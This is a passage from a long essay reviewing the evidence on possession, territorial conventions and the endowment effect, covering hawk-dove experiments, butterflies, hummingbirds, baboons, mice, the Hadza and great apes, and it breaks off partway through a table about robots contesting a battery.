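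The inference is weaker if inspection takes no time or computing power. Challengers would then have no reason to stop checking, and they might detect the first holders willing to yield before many others became willing too. But reading another agent's full record takes at least some time and computing power, and even a small amount matters in the model.

### Possession in the laboratory

Fabbri and colleagues tested whether people today use possession to settle disputes when no law tells them to. They had 474 people, mostly students at a university in Rome, play a hawk-dove game for money. Participants played 30 rounds in groups of six and were paired at random within the group each round. Each pair contested 50 tokens, worth one euro. If one player fought and the other gave way, the fighter got all 50. If both fought, each lost 25, and if neither did, each got 15. The instructions called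 the choices "A" and "B" and never mentioned property.

Before each contest, something happened to distinguish the two players. In three versions of the experiment, one of them received the tokens, and in the other two they received different colors that had no effect on the payoffs:

| Version | What distinguished the players | How they got it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor | Holding the tokens | Moving more on-screen sliders into place in a minute | Holders usually fought and challengers usually gave way |
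| Treasure Trove | Holding the tokens | Being first to find and enter a hidden code | Similar |
| Gift | Holding the tokens | Chance | Similar, but with less coordination |
| Master Red | A color | Being first to find and enter a hidden code | The finder usually fought and the other player gave way |
| Lucky Red | A color | Chance | No clear rule in 14 of 15 groups |

People hardly used a random color as a cue, though in theory it should work as well as possession, since both players can see it and neither gains or loses by it. When one player held the tokens, groups moved towards the bourgeois rule, and the reverse rule never became established. This fits the idea that possession stands out more than an arbitrary label does.

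But effort seems to have mattered at least as much as possession. Players coordinated about as well on a color that one of them had earned by finding the code as on tokens earned the same way. They coordinated better on the earned color than on tokens received by chance. Possession helped most when neither player had earned anything. When only luck distinguished the players, challengers fought less often if their opponent held the tokens than if the two merely had different colors.

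In *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property* (DeScioli and Wilson, 2011), participants controlled characters in a virtual world, where they could gather food worth real money and fight one another for it. When the food grew in patches, the character that reached a patch first was more likely to win. When it was spread evenly, costly fights were rare, and arriving first gave no such advantage. This supports the view that rules of possession develop where disputes are costly, although a higher chance of winning doesn't show that latecomers respected the first arrival.

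The participants in both experiments grew up in societies with property, so they may have learned the rule before taking part. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge this, but cite studies of young children as a reason to think that respect for possession is partly innate. However, children in some societies respect ownership more strongly than children in others. The experiments are evidence that adults readily use possession and effort to decide who gets a resource without fighting, but weaker evidence that people without a culture of property would choose the same rule.

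## Do animals settle territory by convention?

For some years, the best evidence that animals follow the rule "the holder of a territory wins" came from the speckled wood butterfly. Butterflies have no laws or customs about property, so if they follow this rule too, human culture can't be the reason.

In the summer of 1976, the zoologist Nick Davies spent five weeks watching speckled wood butterflies near Oxford (interview in Sridhar 2018, *Revisiting Davies 1978*). Some males perched in patches of sunlight on the woodland floor and waited for females. As the sun moved, each patch shifted 20 or 30 meters across the floor in a day, and its male went with it. Other males patrolled the treetops. If one of them flew down into an occupied patch, the two males spiraled around each other for a few seconds, and then the newcomer left.

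Davies netted some of the holders to find out whether other males wanted their patches. In every case, another male came down from the canopy and began to defend the patch. When Davies then released the original holder, the newcomer won every time. Davies had expected the original holder to win easily, since it might have held the patch for hours and the newcomer for only a few minutes.

He also released some captured males onto patches that were still empty, and the males quickly took the patches back. In five cases, he slipped a second male into an occupied patch without the holder noticing, so that both males behaved as holders. When they met, they fought far harder than usual. The economist Herbert Gintis, quoted in Bet On It's *Gintis on the Evolution of Private Property*, reports that such contests lasted ten times as long as ordinary ones.

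The bourgeois rule predicts both the newcomers' victories and the hard fights between two holders. Theorists eagerly took up the result, although Davies didn't know about their work when he did the study.

The experiment had some gaps. A male that returns to an empty patch after being netted still wants it and can still fly, but he may not fight as well as before. Davies also didn't record who won the fights between two holders. He marked his butterflies with colored spots without checking whether the colors affected the fights. They may have, since *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies* cites a later study in which speckled woods with a red spot won more often than those with a green one. But colors alone are unlikely to have made the newcomer win every time.

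### Holders who came back and won

In Sweden, the same species behaved differently. For *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly*, Wickman and Wiklund (1983) filmed males fighting over sunlit patches. The encounters averaged 50 and 85 seconds on the first two days. When a holder left his patch voluntarily and returned to find another male there, he usually won it back.

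Body heat might explain the Oxford result. Stutt and Willmer found in 1998 that territory holders were warmer than challengers, and a warm butterfly may fly better. A male in a net would cool down while the newcomer basked. Davies doubted this explanation because his newcomers came from a canopy that was also in full sun.

Kemp and Wiklund (2004), in *Residency effects in animal contests*, tested both explanations in experiments on two populations. They concluded that neither possession nor body temperature decided who won. Instead, they suggested that naturally aggressive males tend to become holders, and that each victory makes a male more likely to win again. *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly* supports the first suggestion. In contests between males that had never fought over a territory before, with neither clearly the holder, more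 active males were more likely to win, while age and body shape made little difference.

Motivation also affects which male wins a territory. Gremban (2016), in *Are Territory Disputes Between Male Butterflies Influenced by Motivation?*, describes an experiment by Martin Bergman, Martin Olofsson and Christer Wiklund with 60 pairs of male butterflies. After one male in each pair had won five contests in a row over a sunlit patch, the researchers removed him. The loser spent half an hour either with a female or alone in a cage, then took over the empty patch. When the winner returned, losers that had been with a female won 53% of the rematches, compared with 17% for losers that had been alone.

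Under the bourgeois rule, the losers should have won nearly all of these rematches, because they now held the patch. If the returning winners still took themselves to be the holders too, possession would have favored neither side, and equally good fighters would each have won about half the time. A result of 17% suggests that the original winners were better at these contests. The 53% suggests that a male will also persist for longer if he has reason to think the place is worth having. A sunlit patch often is worth having. *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly* reports that, in an outdoor cage with one large patch of sun, the male that held the patch got about twice as many matings as the one that didn't.

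Leimar and McNamara conclude from this later work that Davies's apparent success for game theory did not hold up. They think holders across the animal kingdom usually win because they are better fighters or value winning more.

Davies now largely agrees, and says he adopted the idea of an arbitrary rule too quickly. He thinks challengers near Oxford gave up because sunlit patches were plentiful. Most males got one sooner or later, so a patch wasn't worth a long fight. But this explains only why the contests were short. If patches are easy to get, the holder has as good a reason to leave as the challenger, and something still has to determine which of them goes. So the males near Oxford may have been following a convention after all, unless the net had weakened the returning males.

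### Gilbert's swallowtails

People often cite another butterfly experiment, which Larry Gilbert never published, in support of the convention view. Male swallowtails gather on hilltops, where females come to mate, and other males seldom challenge the one at the top. According to Yee, Gilbert took pairs of males chosen at random and let each hold the same hilltop on alternate days, keeping it in a dark room on its days off. After about two weeks, both males were chasing away every intruder. Gilbert then released them on the hilltop together, and they fought for many minutes and injured each other badly.

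A virus wiped out Gilbert's butterflies before he could finish the work, so nobody can check how many pairs he tested. He chose the males at random, so it's unlikely that they all became successful holders by being unusually strong. However, each had won every contest for two weeks. If winning makes a butterfly more persistent, as Kemp and Wiklund suggest, two such males would fight for a long time whether or not swallowtails have a rule about possession.

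### Are the butterflies fighting at all?

Takeuchi (2016), in *Agonistic display or courtship behavior?*, questions whether these encounters are disputes over territory. Most butterflies have no weapons, and he finds no evidence that a male can reliably tell the sex of another butterfly in flight. He proposes that each male chases the other in the hope that it is a female, and leaves when that seems too unlikely. *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies* uses a similar idea to explain why, in an experiment, encounters between male black swallowtails lasted longer when researchers had colored one of them like a female.

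If Takeuchi is right, the male that leaves is like someone who follows a stranger down the street, thinking it is a friend, and then realizes the mistake. He neither respects the holder nor fears him. The encounter still determines who gets the patch, but neither male needs to treat it as a dispute. The injuries in Gilbert's report are hard to reconcile with the claim that butterflies can't hurt each other, and Takeuchi himself mentions a species whose males grapple in the air and fall to the ground in 10% of contests. But if an encounter carries almost no risk of injury, a challenger in the basic hawk-dove game has little reason to retreat. Butterflies may therefore have been a poor choice for testing that model.

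### Who wins, and who was willing to fight

Kokko and colleagues accept that holders often differ from challengers in strength or motivation, but they deny that this rules out a convention. Their model of territorial animals produced respect for holders even among equally good fighters. It predicts which animals will be willing to fight, whereas most field studies record which animals win.

Counting victories doesn't show whether challengers respect ownership. If every challenger attacks, holders may still win 80% of the fights because they are stronger. Kokko and colleagues think Kemp and Wiklund's butterflies fit this pattern, since contests always began immediately.

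Studies can also underestimate respect for ownership by counting only fights. A study of fighting in cichlid fish left out the 95% of encounters in which the intruder simply retreated. If the bigger fish won all the remaining fights, a reader might conclude that size decides everything, even though nearly all encounters ended without a fight. But many of the retreating fish may just have been passing through, so the 95% doesn't measure how often intruders respect ownership.

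A researcher who measures enough features will also probably find some difference between holders and challengers, but that difference may have nothing to do with why holders win. Takeuchi's review lists several butterfly species in which holders are larger, one in which they are smaller, and others, including the speckled wood, in which researchers found no difference in size. Holders are older in some species and younger in others.

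The later experiments are good evidence against a pure convention in Swedish speckled wood butterflies, because researchers changed who held the patch and what the males had experienced. They are weaker evidence about other species. Leimar and McNamara's general conclusion is probably right about the fights that happen, but it is harder to explain why animals so often don't fight.

### When a territory is worth defending

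Whether the holder wins is a separate question from whether animals hold territory at all. The ornithologist Jerram Brown argued in 1964 that animals should defend a resource only if it is **economically defendable**, meaning that they gain more from keeping others out than they lose by doing so.

Suppose a hummingbird can use up to 40 units of nectar a day, on top of what it burns chasing rivals. If it shares a patch of flowers, it gets a third of the nectar. If it defends the patch, it gets all the nectar but burns 20 units on chases.

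| Nectar in the patch each day | What the bird gains by sharing | What it gains by defending | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | −5 | Share |
| 60 | 20 | 40 | Defend |
| 150 | 40 (all it can use) | 40 (all it can use) | Share and avoid the effort |

With these numbers, defending the patch is worthwhile if it produces between 30 and 120 units. If twice as many rivals turn up and the bird burns 40 units chasing them, the range shrinks to 60 to 120 units. The same bird may therefore defend a patch one week and share it the next.

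The speckled wood butterflies near Oxford behaved this way. On cloudy days warm enough for flying, there were no sunlit patches to hold, and all the males patrolled the canopy. Davies had earlier studied pied wagtails, whose territories ran along a river. When a territory had little food, its owner went elsewhere to feed but kept returning to chase off intruders. Davies suspected that this stopped newcomers from learning the place well enough to value it. John Krebs later found some support for this in great tits. He removed territory owners, let newcomers settle, and released the owners after different lengths of time. The longer a newcomer had been there, the harder it was to dislodge.

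Mendiola-Islas, Lara and colleagues watched 20 territorial male white-eared hummingbirds in a Mexican fir forest for 160 hours (*Residency in white-eared hummingbirds (Hylocharis leucotis) and its effect in territorial contest*, 2016). They recorded 197 intrusions, and no holder lost his territory. But 87 of the intruders belonged to two larger species, and these birds usually fed anyway. A holder might chase one for a few seconds, but the intruder then went back to the flowers. Holders were better at keeping out their own species, especially from small territories, perhaps because they were more likely to notice an intruder there.

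In this forest, "the resident always wins" is true only if winning means keeping a perch, because the holders often lost nectar. The larger birds mostly fed along routes between scattered flowers and may never have wanted a territory, so the fact that they didn't evict anyone is poor evidence that they respected the holders' claims.

At the other extreme, animals fight to the death when losing would leave them with nothing, as Grafen's desperado effect predicts. Leimar and McNamara give the example of newly emerged honeybee queens. At most one can inherit the colony, and they kill each other even though they are probably related. Male fig wasps also fight dangerously over females that emerge in the same fig, and injuries are worse in species where fewer females emerge.

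### Baboons with a can of food

Researchers can test respect for possession more directly by giving an animal something that a stronger one would want. In a 1985 experiment that Gintis describes, Sigg and Falett gave a can of food to a low-ranking hamadryas baboon, which could eat from it for five minutes while a dominant baboon watched from the next cage. They then let the dominant baboon in and recorded whether it took the can within 30 minutes.

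Dominant males never took the can from another male, but took it from females two thirds of the time. Dominant females took it from other females half the time. They tended to leave it if the holder was one or two ranks below them, and to take it if the gap was three ranks or more.

Gintis presents this as a test of respect for property, and the restraint between males is striking because one of the two was always dominant. But the holder's sex and rank made a difference, which they shouldn't have if possession alone had settled the matter. A baboon weighing only the risk of a fight would behave in much the same way, because a male is more dangerous than a female, and a rival close in rank is more dangerous than a distant one. It would help to know whether a dominant male takes the can when the other male has left it behind and can't fight for it.

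*Gintis on the Evolution of Private Property* also treats territorial behavior as an endowment effect that even butterflies have. This confuses defending a patch with being attached to it. Davies showed that a butterfly will drive rivals out of its patch, but nobody tested whether it would refuse to move if offered a better one.

### Mice that divided a maze

Choe, Byun and colleagues (2017) report a clearer case of an arbitrary rule in *Mice in social conflict show rule-observance behavior enhancing long-term benefit*. They fitted mice with small headsets that could stimulate a reward center in the brain. Two mice had to enter the middle of a maze together to start a round. A light then came on at random in the left or right arm, and the first mouse to reach it received up to five seconds of stimulation. If the other mouse followed it in, the stimulation stopped for both.

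At first, the mice in each of the 19 pairs competed for both arms. Over 20 daily sessions, many pairs divided the maze. One mouse took the reward when the left arm lit up, and its partner took it when the right arm did. Of the 38 mice, 23 left the partner's side alone more often than expected by chance. By the end, pairs in which both mice did so shared the rewards almost equally and completed 2.26 rounds a minute, compared with 1.39 for pairs in which neither did.

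Part of this restraint lost the mice nothing, since a mouse that arrived second got no reward and only stopped its partner's. When the researchers changed the setup so that a second mouse no longer stopped the stimulation, almost all the later rounds ended with both mice in the same arm. But the mice in the original setup also stopped racing to the other's side, where they might have arrived first. In the last rounds that the researchers analyzed, when one mouse in a rule-following pair reached its reward, the other was still in the middle 86% of the time and in the same arm only 2% of the time.

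To check whether the mice had just formed a habit of going to one side, the researchers paired up mice that had both learned to take the left, or both the right. At least one mouse in each new pair had to change sides, yet these pairs settled on a division faster than the original pairs had. Mice in rule-following pairs also became more forgiving. Early on, a mouse whose partner had just broken the rule broke it in the next round 59% of the time, compared with 23% by the end.

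The light worked more like the coin toss or traffic light that can settle a dispute between robots. Choe and colleagues compare the mice's behavior to the bourgeois strategy, but that strategy depends on who holds the resource first, and neither mouse held an arm before the light came on. Which mouse took which side was arbitrary, and both gained from having some division. This is good evidence that animals can learn a convention, although 15 of the 38 mice didn't.

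The brain stimulation experiment is weaker evidence that mice respect what another animal is holding. In another version, five pairs of hungry mice competed for food pellets. They were aggressive in 57% of those sessions, compared with 8% of sessions with brain stimulation. Dominant mice got more of the food, and latecomers sometimes snatched a pellet from the other mouse's paws. Hunger may have made the pellets worth fighting for. A latecomer could also steal and use a pellet, but not the stimulation.

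### Why defence is so widespread

Kokko and colleagues list cases, from sea urchins to mammals, in which earlier arrivals have the advantage. These groups have evolved separately for more than 500 million years, so they are unlikely to have all inherited the behavior from one ancestor. This is strong evidence that defending a resource is not peculiar to humans.

Strassmann and Queller offer an explanation that doesn't require animals to have a concept of ownership. Every organism evolves to control, protect and invest in its own body, and some come to treat things outside the body the same way, such as a nest, a store of food or a mate. An animal that keeps control of a resource can use it sparingly and improve it, whereas one that shares it with rivals has reason to use it up before they do. Keeping control works best when the resource is valuable, durable and defensible. Few things an animal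 uses meet all three conditions, which may be another reason, besides the lack of institutions, why animals have less property than humans do.

This supports what the convergence view says about control and defense, but only for agents with self-referring goals. Animals tend to behave as if they had such goals because natural selection favors those that leave more descendants of their own. When relatives share the benefits, the boundary of "mine" often widens to include them. Strassmann and Queller point out that social animals can divide the work, with some guarding the nest while others look for food. This resembles the paperclip makers that pool their steel because they share a goal. Animals can't show whether an agent with an impersonal goal and no relatives would guard anything for itself.

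In these studies, respect for another's possession is much less common than defence, and it seldom lasts once the holder leaves. Jays hide their food, and may move it if a competitor has been watching. The wagtails had to keep coming back to chase off intruders. In his experiment, Davies could give a newcomer time to settle only because other males moved in once the holder was gone, usually within seconds, according to Gintis.

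## Do all humans value things more once they own them?

Economists have often offered people something better in exchange for what they own. Their interest began with puzzling anecdotes. Research Live's *New frontiers* quotes one about an economist who had bought Bordeaux at $10 a bottle and seen its auction price rise to $200. The economist occasionally drank some, but would neither sell a bottle for $200 nor buy another at that price. Richard Thaler, who noticed many such cases, named the pattern the endowment effect in 1980.

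### Mugs, chocolate and tokens

Knetsch (1989), in *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves*, tested three groups of students at the University of Victoria. He gave 76 of them a coffee mug, asked them to fill in a questionnaire, and then offered to swap the mug for a bar of Swiss chocolate. They only had to hold up a piece of colored paper to trade, but 89% kept the mug. Another 87 students started with the chocolate, and 90% of them kept it. The other 55 started with neither and chose one, and 56% took the mug.

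If ownership made no difference, about 56% of each group should have preferred the mug, so 44% of the students who started with a mug and 56% of those who started with chocolate should have swapped. These two shares should add up to 100% however popular each item is, so the expected trading rate is 50% on average. In Knetsch's classes, 11% of the students who started with a mug and 10% of those who started with chocolate swapped.

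A swap shows which item someone prefers, but not how strongly. If most students liked the mug and the chocolate about equally, even a slight reluctance to trade would have stopped them. Experiments with prices suggest that the reluctance can be substantial. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave mugs to half of a class of 44 at Cornell University and let the other half buy them with their own money. If owning a mug did not affect how much students valued it, about 11 of the 22 mugs should have changed hands in each round. Only about a fifth as many did, because the typical owner asked more than twice what the typical buyer would pay. Trading did not increase over four rounds.

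The same students had first traded tokens, which the experimenters promised to buy back from each student at a different price. The rules were almost the same as for the mugs, and the students traded 33 tokens over three rounds, exactly the number predicted. So trading costs and confusing instructions don't explain why so few students sold their mugs.

Another experiment, with 77 students, dealt with the effect of wealth that separated the robots' buying and selling prices:

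| Role | Decision at each possible price | Median value of the mug |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | Keep the mug already received, or sell it | $7.12 |
| Chooser | Take a mug, or take the money | $3.12 |
| Buyer | Pay for a mug, or go without | $2.87 |

Sellers and choosers both went home with either a mug or money, so neither group was richer. The only difference was that the sellers already had the mug. The gap between $7.12 and $3.12 is therefore a much better measure of attachment than an ordinary gap between buyers' and sellers' prices.

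### Did people misunderstand the experiments?

Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler suspected that the experimental procedures were producing the gap. In many of these experiments, people state a price and the experimenter then draws the actual price at random, so that nobody gains by bluffing. Knetsch used a practice task of this kind in another experiment. A student has a ticket worth $2.50 and states the lowest price they would accept for it, in whole dollars. The experimenter draws a price between $0 and $5. If the drawn price is at least as high as the student's, the ticket sells for the drawn price. The best answer is $3. A student who asks for $5, as one might when haggling, misses the chance to sell the ticket for $3 or $4 when one of those prices is drawn.

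Knetsch stopped the experiment in any group where more than a quarter of the students got this wrong. In the remaining groups, students who started with chocolate bars still valued them at about $1.83 on average, while students who started with dollar bills valued the chocolate bars at $0.90.

In 2005, Plott and Zeiler reported that the gap disappeared when they gave people extensive training and practice. In 2007, they argued that experimental procedures could also explain why people are reluctant to swap an item they have been given. People may take the gift as a hint that the experimenter thinks it is the better item, and keeping a mug they are already holding takes less effort than exchanging it.

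Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, repeated the 2005 experiment, with its training and practice rounds, and still found a gap for mugs. The gap persisted even among participants who never made a clearly bad choice in the practice rounds, which used lotteries. This is hard to explain if misunderstanding is the main cause.

Researchers have since found the effect outside the classroom. *The Endowment Effect in the General Population* (Fehr and Kübler, 2022) added a swap to a survey of German households. Interviewers showed each household a towel and a notebook with a pen, each worth about €5, handed over one picked at random by software, and offered to exchange it at the end of the interview. Of about 2,800 respondents, 32% accepted, well below the expected 50% but well above the roughly 10% in Knetsch's classes. The procedure followed Plott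 and Zeiler's recommendations. Whether people knew from the start that they could swap made no difference.

In *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023) surveyed 4,000 American adults with real money at stake and found that they asked more to sell lotteries they owned than they would pay to buy them. Kurt, Livingston and Young (2025), in *Using Bayes Factor Functions to synthesize evidence from replications of experiments*, registered several new replications of the original mug experiment to calculate how likely it is that the effect exists. On present evidence, the effect exists, at least in societies with markets, though its size varies considerably with the goods and the procedure.

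### Why owners ask for more

The usual explanation is **loss aversion**, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. Suppose a towel is worth *T* to its owner and a notebook is worth *N*. In the standard model, an owner who swaps gets the value of the notebook, and also feels a gain from getting it and a loss from giving up the towel. If the gain adds another *N* and the loss subtracts 2*T*, because losses count double, swapping is worth 2*N* − 2*T* and keeping the towel is worth *T*. So the owner will swap only if the notebook is worth at least one and a half times as much as the towel.

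If loss aversion explains the endowment effect, people who are more averse to losses should trade less. Fehr and Kübler measured loss aversion by offering hypothetical gambles with an equal chance of winning €45 or losing some amount between €5 and €55. People who turned down more gambles were no less likely to trade. Chapman and colleagues also found little connection between loss aversion and the endowment effect, although some smaller studies have found one. In *Reference Dependence and the Structure of the WTA/WTP Gap*, Charles-Cadogan (2026) calls the endowment effect one of the most robust findings in behavioral economics, but considers results like these a problem for the usual explanation.

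People may also ask more for a mug than they would pay for it because they dislike bad deals, not because they are attached to it. If a mug sells for $6 in the shops, someone who thinks it is worth only $3 may refuse to sell it for $4, yet never consider buying one. A dislike of bad deals doesn't easily explain Knetsch's swaps, though. The mug cost $4.95 in the university bookstore and the chocolate about $6 in local shops, so the students who kept their mugs were turning down the more expensive item.

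People also seem to trade more when they have less money. In Germany, people with higher incomes traded less, and people traded more just before payday than just after it. Fehr and Kübler cite an experiment with small-scale farmers in rural Zambia that also found more trading when money was tight, so the effect isn't limited to rich countries. These results suggest that people become less reluctant to part with things when they can't afford to keep the wrong ones.

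### Hunter-gatherers with biscuits and lighters

All of these people lived with money and trade to some degree. Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues looked for the effect among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers who live around Lake Eyasi in northern Tanzania (*Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect*, 2014). The Hadza own little beyond what they can carry, such as knives, bows and clothes. People in a camp share food almost equally, and anyone with two knives can expect others to demand one.

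Some camps had much more contact with outsiders than others. By 2010, when the experiment took place, 10 to 20 carloads of tourists visited the area around the village of Mangola each week in the high season, up from about one in 1995. The Hadza there sold the tourists bows and arrows, and often bought food and alcohol in the village. Tourists rarely reached the camps to the west and southeast of the lake, because finding them could take days of driving off road.

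The researchers tested 91 adults from eight camps: 46 from the exposed area around Mangola and 45 from the isolated area. Each person could swap one kind of biscuits for another and, in a separate trial, one lighter for another. To address Plott and Zeiler's concerns, the researchers randomly assigned each camp to one of two procedures. In the first, the experimenter handed the participant an item and then offered the swap. In the second, she put both items on the ground, tossed a coin to decide which one belonged to the participant, and handed over nothing until the participant had chosen.

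| Share of offers accepted | Item in hand | Coin toss, nothing in hand | Both procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated camps | 59% | 44% | 53% |
| Exposed camps | 27% | 23% | 25% |

The 53% in the isolated camps is close to the 50% we would expect if ownership made no difference. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be from 43% to 64%, so these Hadza might still be slightly reluctant to trade, but much less so than those around Mangola. The difference between the areas appeared under both procedures, though it was smaller and less certain with the coin toss. The main weakness is that exposure varied between camps rather than individuals, and there were only eight camps.

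It seems unlikely that these results arose because the Hadza who were more attached to their possessions had moved to Mangola. Nearly all of them would have had to move, and few people seem to have moved between the two sides of the lake. In an earlier study, only 3.8% of social ties among camps on the two sides crossed the lake. The items were not much more familiar around Mangola either, since the village's stands sold neither the lighters nor that kind of biscuit. Within each area, a camp's distance from the village made no difference.

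Apicella and colleagues warn against concluding that markets cause the endowment effect. The Hadza around Mangola had also seen new goods, watched Westerners deal with one another, and encountered new ideas about ownership and payment for work. Any of these might have changed how they felt about their possessions.

In 2003, the economist John List found that experienced sports card traders showed no endowment effect. They were the only other group without it that Apicella and colleagues knew of. This result would also be hard to explain if market exposure simply produced the effect. The card traders who lacked it had the most market experience, whereas the Hadza who lacked it had the least.

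The card traders may have learned to overcome their attachment, or people who hate parting with cards may soon leave the trade. The traders may also see whatever they receive as stock to resell. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler didn't expect the effect for goods that people hold only to resell, and they found none in their experiments with tokens. The isolated Hadza had no such reason to see biscuits as stock, so the two groups probably lack the effect for different reasons.

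### Apes that kept the food they liked less

Apicella and colleagues cite experiments in which capuchin monkeys, trained to trade with researchers, showed both loss aversion and an endowment effect. This suggests that attachment to possessions doesn't come only from human culture.

In *Using an evolutionary approach to improve predictive ability in the social sciences*, Brosnan and Jones (2023) describe a series of experiments on great apes, modeled on Knetsch's. Each ape chose between two foods on one day. On other days, it received one of them and could trade it for the other. Apes that received their favorite food almost always kept it, but many also kept the food they liked less. Separate checks showed that the apes were willing to trade with the experimenter but didn't do so every time.

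The effect was weaker or absent for toys. When chimpanzees had a tool for getting food but the food was missing or out of reach, they nearly always traded the tool, but when the food was within reach, they often kept even the tool they liked less.

Another team, led by Patricia Kanngiesser, also tested great apes with food and tools. The results from the two groups of researchers don't entirely agree:

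| | Food | Toys | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | Effect | No effect, or the reverse | Effect only with food in reach in one study, none in another |
| Bonobos | Effect | Not tested | No effect |
| Gorillas | Effect | Weak or no effect | No effect |
| Orangutans | Effect in one study, none in another | Weak or no effect | No effect |

Brosnan and Jones think the effect evolved because, before anyone could enforce a bargain, an animal that gave up what it held might end up with nothing. They therefore expected the effect to be strongest for things that matter to survival. But good sense or impatience could explain some of the same results. An ape holding food can eat sooner by keeping it than by trading it, and a chimpanzee with an adequate tool and food within reach has a reason to start using the tool instead of trading it. By the definition used here, an animal that keeps something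 only to eat sooner isn't attached to it. A better test would make the ape wait equally long to eat whether it traded or not.

Brosnan and Jones report a similar pattern in people. Raters scored 24 items on six factors, such as health, social status and basic needs, to measure how much each item would have mattered to survival and reproduction. The items ranged from free healthcare for life to half a pound of packing peanuts. Other participants gave hypothetical buying and selling prices for the items. The scores accounted for 52% of the variation in the size of the endowment effect.

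The relationship is strong, but wealth may explain part of it. People can't pay more for lifelong healthcare than they have or can borrow, but they can ask any amount to give it up. A limited budget hardly affects what they would pay for packing peanuts, so the gap between buying and selling prices would be larger for healthcare even if people had no attachment to what they owned.

### How children come to respect what others hold

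The swaps tested attachment rather than respect. Very young children seem to claim things before they respect the claims of others.

Gintis describes a 1982 study in which Roger Bakeman and John Brownlee watched children at a day care center try to take toys from one another. One group was one to two years old, and the other was three to four. In both groups, a child was more likely to get a toy if they had played with it within the last minute. A child's dominance rank in the group also made a difference.

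Whether a toddler holding the toy resisted giving it up depended mainly on which child was dominant, but for preschoolers it depended mainly on whether the other child had just had it. So the toddlers acted on their own earlier possession but took little notice of anyone else's, while the preschoolers seemed to accept another child's earlier possession as a reason to let go. By three or four, though, children have often heard an adult say "she had it first", so the study can't show whether the older children had matured or had learned the rule.

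The four-year-olds who rarely took all of a partner's gummy bears fit this pattern, unlike the apes in the same experiment. Chimpanzees therefore hold on to food in their own hands and also take food that others have worked for. In children, whatever causes the tendency to hold on to their own food evidently doesn't also cause them to take other people's.

### Competition, cooperation and the self

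Boyer thinks that people's intuitions about ownership come from two evolved systems. One handles competition for resources, and many other species have it too. The other handles cooperation that benefits everyone involved, such as sharing and trade. Together they respond to cues in a situation and produce thoughts like "this is hers" or "that is not mine". People don't need to have learned a social norm or hold a theory of ownership to have these thoughts. Boyer applies the model to ordinary belongings, disputed land, seats on a bus and places in a queue.

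This could explain why apes that compete for food don't respect one another's earnings. They share our competitive system but may lack enough of the cooperative one. It also implies that people would show less respect towards those they don't cooperate with. But Friedman (2023) objects in *Ownership and willingness to compete for resources* that the model may not match people's intuitions, and that keeping track of how strongly others are motivated to compete might demand too much mental effort.

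Hood (2023), in *Ownership as a component of the extended self*, accepts that competition and cooperation can establish ownership but thinks the model omits how people's possessions become part of who they are. Nancekivell and Pesowski (2023), in *Ownership as an extension of self*, go further and argue that this extended self is a more likely basis for the psychology of ownership than Boyer's two systems.

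Hood's idea is better suited to explaining attachment. If my mug is part of me, I lose more by selling it than a chooser does by taking the money. Attachment would then plausibly vary with how people think of themselves. Apicella and colleagues cite a study in which students of East Asian descent showed a weaker endowment effect than students of Western descent. In the same study, encouraging people to feel part of a group weakened the effect. The Hadza, who share so much, might be a more extreme case.

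But people also overvalue lotteries they have only just received, and it is hard to see how a lottery could become part of anyone's identity so quickly. Chimpanzees stop overvaluing a tool when the food is out of reach, which would be strange if they valued the tool as part of the self. The extended self may explain our feelings about a wedding ring or an old guitar better than it explains the laboratory results. Boyer's model does more to explain who gets a thing and who leaves it alone than why the owner values it more.

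### Innate, learned or triggered?

If attachment were an innate bias that affected everyone regardless of circumstances, the isolated Hadza should have kept their biscuits and lighters. This is only one study of a few camps, and some people might have traded reluctantly to please the visitors. But politeness could explain the difference only if it were much weaker around Mangola. The study is reasonably good evidence against a bias that is always present, but it doesn't settle whether humans are born with a tendency towards one.

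Evidence from apes and young children is harder to explain if people simply learn to be attached to what they own. Apicella and colleagues point out that these groups are less isolated from human customs than they seem. American children encounter money and private ownership early, and primates must learn to trade before researchers can test them. Even so, nobody taught the apes to keep the food they liked less, and it would be surprising if training them to trade had made them reluctant to trade.

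The remaining possibility is that the effect comes from an inherited mechanism that needs the right conditions. Apicella and colleagues suggest two versions. Dealing with others through exchange might activate the mechanism, which would explain why the effect appears in trained apes and in the Hadza who sell to tourists. Or the mechanism might be active from the start, and the customs of hunter-gatherers suppress it. People may have little reason to grow attached to a second knife if others in the camp can demand it. Brosnan and Jones take the compatible view that culture influences the effect but doesn't explain how it arose.

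An inherited mechanism with a trigger fits the evidence best, but partly because almost any pattern of results could fit it until someone identifies the trigger. The two versions make different predictions about people who seldom trade but keep most of what they gather for themselves. If exchange switches attachment on, these people should swap about half the time, like the isolated Hadza. If sharing suppresses attachment, they should hold on to what they have, like the students with their mugs.

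## What kind of selection builds in attachment to possessions?

Overvaluing what one holds seems like a handicap, because it makes an agent turn down good offers. If people and apes inherit this tendency, there must be a reason natural selection didn't replace it with a more accurate sense of value.

Most of the proposed reasons why selection would build in attachment to possessions depend on how other agents respond to it. A bias makes an agent choose badly in the situations it faces, but it can still benefit the agent by keeping the worst situations from arising.

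### Fighting for more than the thing is worth

In *The evolution of private property*, Gintis (2007) models the endowment effect as respect for possession in a world without courts. He gives the example, quoted by Econlib (2013), of a pair of sparrows that spent days building a nest in his garden, which would have been just as useful to another pair. If the two pairs were equally strong and valued the nest equally, each would have an even chance of winning it, so it is puzzling that sparrows build nests instead of stealing them. His solution is that holders value a thing more because they hold it.

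The robots' battery shows how this could work. Suppose the battery is worth four deliveries and the loser of a fight loses six. If robot A calculates its average payoff, it lets go when robot B attacks and won't stop, because fighting would average −1 (half of 4 minus half of 6). But if A is attached to the battery and acts as if it were worth ten deliveries, fighting seems to be worth +2, so A fights.

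| Holder | If B attacks | B's average gain from attacking | What B does | Deliveries A gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates (values the battery at 4) | Lets go | 4 | Attacks | 0 |
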